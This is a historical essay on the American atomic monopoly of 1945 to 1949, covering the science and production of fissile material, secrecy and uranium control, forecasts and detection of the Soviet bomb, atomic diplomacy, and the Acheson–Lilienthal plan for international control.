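# The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949, and the failed bid for international control of the bomb

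## The bomb in 1945 and the case for a single holder

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one of its own in August 1949. It had built them in a secret wartime program, the Manhattan Project, and dropped two on Japan. During this atomic monopoly, American officials, scientists and critics argued over who should hold the weapon from then on. Many favored "international control", the 1940s term for placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each put a plan before the United Nations, but neither accepted the other's.

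Much of the dispute concerned what can be called the monopoly-for-security argument, the claim that a sufficiently dangerous technology is safest when one holder has it and can keep all others from getting it. The argument outlasted the dispute. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies, including artificial intelligence. They warn that the period is a single case, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side of it than about the American.

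### How a fission bomb works

Fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, releases "an enormous amount of energy", as the American physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. His book, the US government's official account of the Manhattan Project, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

A neutron, one of the uncharged particles in a nucleus, can set off the splitting, and each split releases new neutrons that can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. According to Smyth, a neutron inside a lump of uranium can split a nucleus, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or escape. The reaction keeps going when the splits produce at least as many neutrons as these four processes use up. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so suitable material has a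 critical size above which the reaction starts by itself, because a few stray neutrons are always present.

A bomb has to keep its material in separate pieces, each below the critical size, until detonation, and then bring them together very fast. The energy of the first fissions pushes the material apart, which lets more neutrons escape and stops the reaction. If that happens too early, the bomb fizzles.

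A bomb cannot be made from natural uranium. According to the US Department of Energy, 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the kind a bomb can use. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs so many neutrons that no block of natural uranium metal, however large, will sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain its chain reaction, and the Manhattan Project pursued both kinds, uranium-235 and plutonium.

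The first route was enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The two kinds of uranium react almost identically with other chemicals, so engineers had to separate them by a slight difference in weight. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* describes three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that did this. One bent the paths of charged uranium particles in a magnetic field, one forced uranium gas through a porous barrier, and one used heat in tall columns. None was enough alone, so the Army ran them in series. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, the heat plant raised the uranium-235 share to at most 0.9 percent, the barrier plant raised it to as much as 23 percent as more of that plant came into use, and the magnetic plant raised it to up to 90 percent. Together they produced enough enriched uranium for one wartime bomb, which destroyed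 Hiroshima.

Plutonium was the second route. It hardly exists in nature, so engineers made it in reactors. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* explains that splitting uranium-235 supplies neutrons, and that uranium-238 absorbs some of them and turns into plutonium by way of two short-lived intermediate forms. Chemists then separate the plutonium from the spent uranium. The reactors stood at Hanford, in Washington State, where construction began in mid-1943. The first started up in September 1944, and the first Hanford plutonium reached the bomb designers in February 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *The Plutonium Path to the Bomb*. Each pound of plutonium required about 4,000 pounds of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. Plutonium fueled the first test and the Nagasaki bomb.

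### Public science and scarce factories

Smyth traced almost all the project's technical difficulties to the extreme brevity of the chain reaction, but most of the money went on making fissile material. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) broke down the $1.89 billion the project had cost by the end of 1945. Some 80 percent went on plants to make fissile material, and 4 percent on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Nearly three-quarters of the total was for "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. The money had therefore bought a production system that was still there when the war ended. The project was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to the Department of Energy, but nobody could yet say whether enough of either fissile material would arrive before the end of the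 war.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, made the same point to Congress in 1945. He said there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." In support, Wellerstein cites Germany, whose physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but whose program never reached the industrial stage.

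Physicists in many countries knew about chain reactions and critical mass before Hiroshima, and Wellerstein gives this as a main reason why Smyth could fill his book with physics. Smyth left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the design of the large plants. In his message to Congress on 3 October 1945, Truman likewise called the essential theory "already widely known" and expected foreign research to catch up in time (Truman Library, 1945). He also promised that talks with other governments would not cover the manufacturing processes.

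A country that wanted to keep the bomb to itself therefore had to watch ore, enrichment plants and reactors. Ore looked the most promising, because people thought good uranium was rare. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 percent uranium, as one of only a few known sources fit for weapons work. Uranium had proved more abundant by the 1950s, but policymakers in 1945 could not count on that. Well-informed Americans disagreed widely about how many years all this would delay the Soviet Union.

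### People and dates

Harry Truman became president when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945 and was still president when the monopoly ended. James Byrnes, his secretary of state, at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union over the bomb, but turned to cooperation late in 1945 after finding that the weapon did not help him in negotiations. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project. Dean Acheson, under secretary of state, chaired the committee that asked for the first detailed American plan for international control. Oppenheimer, after Los Alamos, led the consultants who wrote it in early 1946. David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency for dams and electric power, worked on the plan with Acheson, and it is named after both men. Bernard Baruch, a financier, revised it and presented it to the United Nations. Joseph Stalin ruled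 the Soviet Union, and his delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan announces its surrender on 15 August |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada come out for international control in the Agreed Declaration |
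| December 1945 | Stalin agrees to a United Nations commission on atomic energy |
| January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) |
| March 1946 | Acheson and Lilienthal's committee completes its report |
| June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan; Gromyko presents the Soviet one on 19 June |
| December 1946 | The American plan wins ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstain, in effect blocking it |
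| 1 January 1947 | A civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over the Manhattan Project's work |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb; Truman tells the public on 23 September |

The United States had few bombs for much of its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949.

### The argument in four premises

Groves made a version of the case before anyone had tested a bomb. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum to the secretary of war dated 23 April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote that an American lead in atomic weapons would make the country's future much safer and greatly improve the chances of world peace. Truman (1945) went further, defending a monopoly rather than a lead, in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference*, broadcast on the day of the Nagasaki bombing. He called the bomb "too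 dangerous to be loose in a lawless world" and said that the United States, Britain and Canada would keep the secret of its production until somebody found a means of control.

Neither man set the argument out in full. To reach the conclusion that one holder is safest, it needs four premises:

1. The technology is too dangerous for rivals to hold.
2. One holder can keep it from the others.
3. That holder is trustworthy, or others can restrain it.
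4. The world can get to a single holder without going through the catastrophe that a single holder is supposed to prevent.

The argument works only if all of its premises hold at once. The holder may be a nation, an international body or a world government, and a premise that fails for one of these may hold for another.

Hardly anyone in 1945 disputed how destructive the bomb was. Groves's memorandum put each bomb at the equivalent of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of explosive, with 100,000 tons as an eventual possibility. Truman, in his *Personal diary* (1945), called it "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the plan of March 1946, added that there was no adequate military defense against the bomb and that it was especially devastating in a surprise attack. But the first premise is about rivals, and it can be read in two ways. One is that the danger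 depends on who holds the bomb, as Truman implied when he thanked God that it had come "to us, instead of to our enemies". The other is that any two armed rivals are more dangerous than either would be alone, whatever their characters. Someone who believes only the second has no particular reason to prefer an American holder to an international one.

American policy was at odds with itself on the second premise. The Agreed Declaration described atomic bombs as weapons in which "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls this perhaps the most controversial of the Declaration's three grounds for international control. It fairly sets out the opposing case, that the necessary know-how was too extensive for other nations to reproduce independently and that few had the industry to try. It replies that the science was worldwide, that every country wanted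 the same kind of industry to raise its standard of living, and that the incentive to build a bomb was overwhelming. The government denied in public that a national monopoly could last, yet withheld the manufacturing processes as though delay were worth having. These positions are compatible if secrecy only delays other countries, but its value then depends on how long the delay lasts and what the holder does with it. When Truman announced the Soviet explosion, he reminded Americans that the Declaration had ruled out a lasting monopoly four years earlier (Truman Library, 1949).

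Truman expressed the third premise when he said Americans must make themselves "trustees of this new force". An ordinary trustee answers to a court, but the check Truman offered was Congress, where no foreign government had any say. He would ask Congress to control the bomb's production and use. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* mentions the country's historical reluctance to start aggressive wars. Many Americans sincerely believed their country had this reluctance, but it gave Stalin no assurance he could rely on.

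The fourth premise is easy to overlook in the American case, because the United States had become the sole holder as a by-product of a war it was already fighting. For it to remain the sole holder, somebody would have to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Handing the technology to a common owner was also dangerous, because states would have to open their laboratories and give up their plants in some order, and whoever went first would be exposed until the others followed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* observes that suspicion of another country's good faith is a strong incentive to start secret work. If so, an attempt to reach a single holder could speed up the race it was supposed to stop.

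The form of the argument is much older than the bomb. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held in *Leviathan* that people quarrel for gain, safety and reputation, and that without "a common power to keep them all in awe" they live in a state of war. War in this sense does not require actual fighting. Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days more than any one shower. Fear alone is enough to make people attack, so they accept restraint for the sake of their own preservation. If the people are replaced by states that have the atomic bomb among their weapons, the same reasoning supports a single holder. It fits an American monopoly rather badly, though, because Hobbes's common power stands over all the parties to the quarrel, and the United States was one of them.

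### Five positions

Between 1945 and 1949 people proposed five main answers to the question of who should hold the bomb.

- **Keep the monopoly.** The United States should guard the manufacturing secrets and buy up the ore.
- **Give it to an international owner.** An Atomic Development Authority should own or manage all the atomic work that could lead to a bomb, as the American plans of 1946 proposed in different forms.
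- **Ban the bomb first.** States should renounce atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and settle the machinery of control afterwards, as Gromyko proposed.
- **Found a world government.** Nations should give up the power to make war to a common government, since no treaty about one weapon would survive their rivalry.
- **Use force.** The United States should threaten or fight a preventive war, one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while it alone had the bomb.

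These positions rest on different premises, so the fate of each is evidence about the premises behind it. Keeping the monopoly depends above all on the second premise, and the Soviet test bears directly on that premise. An international owner or a world government addresses the worry about trusting one nation, but is harder to establish. The advocates of force had to believe that a war, or the threat of one, would do less harm than the arms race it was meant to prevent. A ban requires no holder, but it still needs some way to stop a state from cheating.

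## Keeping the American monopoly through secrecy and control of uranium

### The case for keeping the bomb

Americans who wanted to keep the bomb pointed first to the imbalance in troops. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, while the Soviet Union kept far more troops in Europe than the Western powers did. The bomb made up part of the difference at a price Congress would pay. Supporters of the monopoly also argued that war was still possible, and that a country that gave up its best weapon would get only other governments' promises in exchange.

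James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, put little faith in such promises. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that he asked on 10 October whether the United States was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". According to a history from OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, he also called the bomb "the property of the American people", which implied that the administration had no right to give it away without the public's consent. He advised Truman to wait or, failing that, to put the question to the UN Security Council, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 67-68 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Much of Congress also opposed sharing. Cabinet notes at the Truman Library record that Senator Kenneth McKellar opposed giving the Russians anything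 that Americans had developed for the bomb. Truman answered that lasting peace required mutual trust.

The best argument for keeping the monopoly was that other countries could cheat on an agreement. In a paper of early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote that no inspection system could be completely effective among sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". Atomic power plants would use the same materials as bombs, and a government could gradually divert them. A few hidden bombs would give a great advantage once everyone else had disarmed. The United States would be especially exposed because its industry was concentrated in relatively few places. American representatives in Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet troops occupied, already had trouble getting around or learning what was going on, and Byrnes doubted that inspectors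 would do any better inside the Soviet Union, according to the State Department minutes of 23 October 1945.

The Joint Chiefs expected the American lead to wane. They wanted the United States to use it while it lasted to negotiate controls, but to disclose nothing about production until safeguards were in force. Groves took a similar position before the Senate. Time reported that he wanted the country to keep making bombs, at about $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed. He added that such a policy would need inspectors who could go "into every man's house", a condition so strict that it was hard to distinguish from a refusal.

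Secrecy and control of uranium looked more attractive the longer the American monopoly was expected to last. In December 1945 Groves told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren, according to a study of the period in the online archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. A lead that long would give the United States time to wait for a better peace or a different government in Moscow, but if the lead lasted only four years, waiting would use up most of the country's bargaining power.

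### Secrecy and the Atomic Energy Act

According to the Joint Chiefs, the secret was mostly industrial "know how", including "top notch" American management. They were willing to let basic theory circulate, but not production data or large numbers of the scientists who knew that data. On 15 August 1945, three days after Smyth's book came out, Truman had ordered that nobody release information on the bomb's development, design or production without his specific approval.

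The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, replaced these wartime rules with permanent law. It gave a five-member civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that made it. It also created a category of information called "restricted data", which covered the manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret unless the commission released it, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could be sentenced to death. The commission could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

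Congress made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, had agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both governments chose to end it. Atomic Archive provides the text in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944); "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. The two leaders kept the agreement so secret that Truman did not know of it when he took office, according to OSTI's account of international control. Congress had not seen the wartime agreements when it passed the Act.

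Officials had meanwhile been trying to replace the agreement with Britain that Roosevelt and Churchill had signed at Quebec in 1943. Groves and Sir John Anderson, who chaired the British government's advisory committee on atomic energy, outlined a new one in November 1945, but the talks stalled. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, appealed to Truman by telegram in April 1946, but Truman declined to help Britain build its own plant. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to make a bomb anyway, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

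The break with Britain put the effort to control the world's uranium at risk, because that effort depended on British help. Advocates of the monopoly relied on it as well as on secrecy, so the break threatened their policy even if, as they could fairly reply, a British bomb was no danger to the United States.

### Buying up the uranium

The United States and Britain had set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944, chaired by Groves, to gain control of uranium and thorium around the world. (Thorium is a metal that reactors can turn into another fissile kind of uranium.) According to the Nuclear Museum, a secret survey called Murray Hill located the ore. The Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, out of sight of Congress, and he used the money to fund the survey and the Trust's purchases. The most valuable deal was with the Belgian government,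 which granted exclusive rights to the Congo's ore.

By December 1945 the Trust was at work on four continents, supervised by the Combined Policy Committee, an American, British and Canadian body. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* describe its work in the Congo, India and Portugal. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years, leaving nothing for anyone else. The company that sold the ore wanted a price tied to gold, but American law forbade that, so the United States agreed to pay a 15 percent premium on its share instead. In Travancore, a state in southern India, mining of thorium-bearing sands had stopped while the British negotiated, and exports were under full control. In Portugal the Trust wanted every uranium deposit, because a country that obtained them could do extensive experimental work.

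Groves told the committee that the Trust sought exclusive control of all deposits and asked it to confirm this policy. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Henry Stimson as secretary of war, saw no alternative until the powers reached some wider arrangement. The committee agreed. In the Agreed Declaration, issued only weeks earlier, the same three governments had called for international control.

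Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, a letter to Patterson, wrote that the Trust had 97 percent of the uranium output of countries that were already producing. Among large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be developed, South Africa, then part of the British Empire, had 60 percent and Sweden 40 percent. The Trust's countries had only 35 percent of the poor deposits that a country might work in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves wrote that there was "no possibility" of controlling all of the world's uranium.

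The Trust had a near-monopoly of cheap uranium, but that would not stop a country willing to pay more. The committee took comfort in the thought that Soviet ore would need "a revolution in extraction technique", though others doubted this at the time. According to another passage in the archive of ICAAD, miners commonly took gold from rock with a fifth of an ounce per ton, and vast quantities of granite held at least that much uranium.

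Secrecy and control of uranium also interfered with each other. The partners had sent all the Trust's wartime uranium to the United States, and in 1946 the British complained, in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, that this left their country with no reserve. Secrecy had cut Britain off from American information, but Britain still had a claim to the ore. In January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right, held since Quebec, to be asked before any use of the bomb. In return it got a limited exchange of information.

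### How long people expected the lead to last

On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks into Truman's presidency, Stimson told him that no other country could build the bomb for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not be the only country to have it indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). Forecasts differed on how many years the monopoly would last. The historian Michael Gordin compares many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Each combined judgments about how hard it was to make a bomb and how capable the Soviets were.

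| Forecaster | When | Soviet bomb expected | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science | September 1944 | In three or four years | The physics was widely known, and a free country could not keep the rest secret for long |
| Groves | September 1945 | Within about ten years | The science would take three years, and industry would take longer |
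| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In perhaps six years | Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues thought them as able as the scientists of Los Alamos |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if built in complete secrecy | Soviet industry was backward and war had ravaged it |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Early 1946 | In five to seven years with foreign equipment, 15 to 20 without | Manufacture was a gigantic undertaking that needed specialized machinery |
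| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | They weighed incentives, talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium |
| CIA | 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | It repeated an estimate of 1947, with little information from inside the Soviet Union |

Truman thus had a wide range of estimates to choose from. The *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, written in September 1945, reported that the best-qualified experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years. Patterson concluded that even a twenty-year monopoly would be temporary, so policy ought to aim at preventing an arms race. In *(W)Archives*, an account of where Groves got his numbers, the historian Houghton (2014) writes that Truman himself thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

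Groves had asked the companies that built his plants about the Soviets' ability to build their own. In May 1945 an official at DuPont, the chemical firm behind the Hanford reactors, told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death". He said the Soviets would not live long enough to build a Hanford, even with American blueprints. On 1 June four industrialists gave evidence to the Interim Committee, which was advising on postwar atomic policy. The vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gas-barrier plant like the one at Oak Ridge, including five to develop the barrier. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated that a plant like Hanford would take them at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans.

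The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the Soviet Union did not need both plants to build it. Carpenter's estimate was therefore the relevant one, and counting from June 1945 it gives 1949 or 1950. Groves had this nearly correct forecast but believed the longer ones. In June 1948, the month the first Soviet production reactor started up in the Urals, he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in under ten years even if the United States had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered.

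### Why the long forecasts failed

Groves was right about many of the obstacles. Gordin finds that the uranium shortage, wrecked industry and competing civilian needs slowed the Soviet project most, and he thinks the Trust's hold on ore hampered it significantly. But Groves overlooked Stalin's power to override these obstacles. Stalin could strip factories from Eastern Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and starve the civilian economy to fund the project. He thus met the condition Groves himself had set for using poor ore, "if no consideration is given to costs."

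Captured uranium also helped the Soviet project. Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Soviet search teams found about that much uranium oxide in Germany in the spring of 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, later said that it saved him about a year. There was also uranium in the old mining districts of Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and of western Czechoslovakia. Groves mentioned neither area in his letter to Patterson, although Czechoslovakia had secretly promised its uranium to the Soviet Union the month before he wrote it.

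The Soviet Union also had spies in the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet designers copied it for their first test. William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. None of the forecasts Gordin collected explicitly allowed for espionage. Even Groves, who knew more than anyone about Soviet penetration of the project, seems not to have considered it. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after Fuchs handed over the design, so the act could not have prevented this loss.

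The Soviets could also learn a good deal from the Smyth Report, which appeared in Russian translation in early 1946, in some 30,000 copies. It identified the methods that had produced fissile material on a large scale. The Americans had pursued several at once because they could not tell which would succeed. Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb would work. The effects of these sources of knowledge are difficult to separate, and the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium. But the knowledge let them commit their scarce uranium and labor to a route they knew to be sound.

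American intelligence was poorly placed to notice. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, according to Gordin. In a memorandum among the CIA's *Nuclear Intelligence* papers, an official complained that Manhattan Project officers claimed a spoken order from the president gave Groves complete authority over foreign atomic intelligence. When CIA operators learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making distilled calcium, which chemists use to extract uranium metal, the agency's estimators ignored the information.

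Gordin also notes that few forecasters specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. They therefore seemed to agree on "five years" in 1945, and it was still the most popular answer in 1948. Even Bush and Conant's estimate of four years is ambiguous, because it depends on the starting date. It is exactly right counted from the end of the war, but a year too short counted from September 1944, when they wrote it.

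### The test of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. It did not announce the test and expected it to remain secret. But in September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had told the air force to build a system for detecting foreign atomic tests, and an interim version was running by the spring of 1949.

An atomic explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that drifts with the wind. American weather planes carried filter papers to catch this debris, and technicians later measured the papers' radioactivity. On 3 September a plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and one of its papers gave 85 counts a minute. According to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's journal, the official threshold for an alert was 50. The air force had recently lowered it from 100, and at that level the paper would not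 have raised an alert.

It was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The air force sent up more planes. Los Alamos and a contractor called Tracerlab analyzed the debris separately, and the Los Alamos chemists concluded that most of its radioactivity came from fission within about the past month. The navy found more debris in rainwater that it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. British planes picked up traces north of Scotland after a warning from the Americans. Analysts used weather records to trace the air back to its origin and date the explosion to within a few days. The debris also showed that the bomb had used plutonium. Bush, Oppenheimer and other experts reviewed the evidence and accepted it.

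On 20 September a CIA office, unaware of these developments, issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the explosion three days later. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that the estimate had been off by a few months, but the committee's chairman then read the mid-1953 date aloud.

### What the monopoly bought in diplomacy

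Secrecy and ore purchases delayed a Soviet bomb without preventing it, so their value depends partly on what the United States gained in the meantime. Before Hiroshima, Byrnes hoped the monopoly would make the Soviet government easier to manage. In September 1945 he went to a conference of foreign ministers in London with the bomb, in Stimson's phrase, "in his pocket". He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria before the United States would recognize them.

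Byrnes made no open threat. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, brought up the bomb himself, jokingly asking whether Byrnes had one in his pocket. Molotov conceded nothing, and the conference broke up in early October without agreement. In Moscow that December, Byrnes settled for a promise of two opposition ministers in each cabinet, which did not loosen communist control of either country.

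Stimson had warned against just this approach. He had once hoped to use the bomb to win changes inside the Soviet Union, but on 11 September 1945 he wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that any such demand would cause so much resentment that change would become less likely.

The next big test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union closed the land routes to Berlin's western sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. In July the United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. The B-29 was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, so newspapers took them for atomic bombers. But none of these planes had been modified to carry an atomic bomb, and Truman kept the country's few atomic bombs in civilian hands. American and British transport planes supplied the western sectors until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

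Gar Alperovitz, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), argued that Truman's officials put off a confrontation over Eastern Europe until they had the bomb and then pressed harder. One apparent success was the postponement of a Bulgarian election in August 1945 after American protests. Barton Bernstein, in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* (1975), likewise found that American leaders had expected the weapon to strengthen their power and help shape the peace. This is good evidence of what they hoped for but much weaker evidence that they got it, since Bulgaria held its election in November 1945 and the communist-led front won.

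Gregg Herken took a more skeptical view in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the most detailed and reliable history of the subject. He argued that officials overestimated how long the monopoly would last and how useful it would be in bargaining because they believed in an atomic secret and trusted Groves's assurances about uranium. The record in Eastern Europe supports his argument.

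The bomb's effect on the Berlin crisis is harder to judge. The American monopoly did not deter the blockade, but Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, which they could easily have done. Churchill said in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept Europe from communism and London from bombardment. His claim assumes that the Soviet Union planned to attack Western Europe, and historians have found little sign of such a plan. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that the bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force and also less willing to compromise, because it feared looking weak. That would explain why it blockaded Berlin but let the planes through. It also fits Burr's account of the period after the Soviet test, in which having a bomb emboldened Stalin to back North Korea's invasion of the South.

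## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for an international owner of dangerous atomic work

### From the Agreed Declaration to the consultants

Three months after Hiroshima, the United States publicly promised to seek international control, before anyone in its government had worked out how to do it. In the Agreed Declaration of 15 November 1945, Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that would do the same. Because the methods for making atomic power were largely the methods for making bombs, the three governments would share industrial methods only once there were "effective enforceable safeguards" (Truman Library, 1945). They proposed a United Nations commission to look for such safeguards and to find a way of removing atomic weapons from national armaments. They also conceded that no safeguards could be guaranteed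 to stop a nation bent on aggression from making the bomb.

The Soviet Union had no part in the declaration, and the commission could do little without it. In December Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow, where he met Molotov and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary. The British dominions secretary reported in a cable, *Addison to Commonwealth Government* (1945), that the Americans wanted the commission to answer to the General Assembly. Molotov wanted it to work under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could each veto a decision.

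The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record the argument of 23 December, in which nobody mentioned the veto. Molotov said that the UN Charter made the Security Council responsible for security, and that people would ask why the three governments had bypassed it. Byrnes replied that the commission could only make recommendations and so needed no direction, and that putting eleven delegates under eleven others from the same states would slow them down. Bevin feared the public would think the commission had forgotten about industry, but he suggested letting the Council send it special instructions on security.

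The final text moved even closer to Molotov's position. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* required the new UNAEC to report to the Security Council, which "shall issue directions" to it on security. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none. The Soviet delegate called it the first important act of the United Nations' joint efforts for peace, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand. Oppenheimer (1948) later wrote in *International Control of Atomic Energy* that the matter had called for talks between heads of state, and that UN delegates could touch on the highest policy only "with difficulty and clumsily".

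Byrnes had meanwhile appointed a committee on 7 January, with Acheson as chairman and Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, as members. Byrnes asked them only to study the safeguards that would protect the United States. At their first meeting they decided that nobody could judge safeguards without a plan, and that other countries would expect the American delegate to bring one. They handed the work to five consultants. Lilienthal was chairman, and Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist. The other three were executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

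The consultants worked almost full time for seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They had expected to list several options and recommend none, but within about a month they agreed on the essentials of one plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan and soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

### Why inspection alone would fail

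*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains why the consultants unanimously gave up the obvious solution they had started from, a treaty outlawing the bomb, with inspectors to catch anyone who cheated. Atomic power and bombs need much the same materials and plants, so the difference lies in what a government intends to do with them, which inspectors cannot see. The treaty would therefore depend on each government's word. Because bombs were most useful in a surprise attack, governments would soon stop trusting their rivals' word.

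More inspectors would not have solved this problem. They would have had to watch every stage from the mine to the bomb, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One gaseous-diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge would have needed about 300 inspectors if a national government ran it. Inspectors would also have had to question people of any rank, examine industrial secrets and track where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else. Sooner or later some official would have obstructed or bribed an inspector, or another government would have accused him of it, and each incident would have become a dispute over national honor.

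The consultants also doubted that good people would take inspection jobs. Barnard and colleagues thought that pure police work would attract the sort of men who joined the prohibition squads, which had enforced the American ban on alcohol. Such men would soon fall behind the science. An inspector cannot look for a machine if he doesn't know the principle behind it, and a government that wanted to cheat would keep that principle secret.

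The consultants still regarded inspection as vital, but they objected to relying on it while nations raced each other in the activities being inspected. The race made governments want to cheat and made every irregularity look like cheating. The consultants concluded that the race had to end before inspection could work.

### Making the activity itself illegal

Barnard and colleagues proposed to take away the lawful work that could serve as cover. If an international body owned all the uranium mines, any other mine would be illegal, and inspectors who found one would not have to discover what its operator meant to do with the ore. They called the opening of such a mine a "red light". A national reactor that made plutonium would also be a red light, even if the government said it was for electricity, as would any interference with an international plant.

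The plan could work only if there were few materials to look for. The consultants therefore spent a chapter on the physics, partly to answer an official who had reportedly said that atomic energy would soon come from clay. They explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and that thorium is useful only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. Rich deposits of both occur under special geological conditions, which limited the area to survey. The consultants did not claim that this would always be true. They wanted a system that would work for a decade or two and could cover new materials later.

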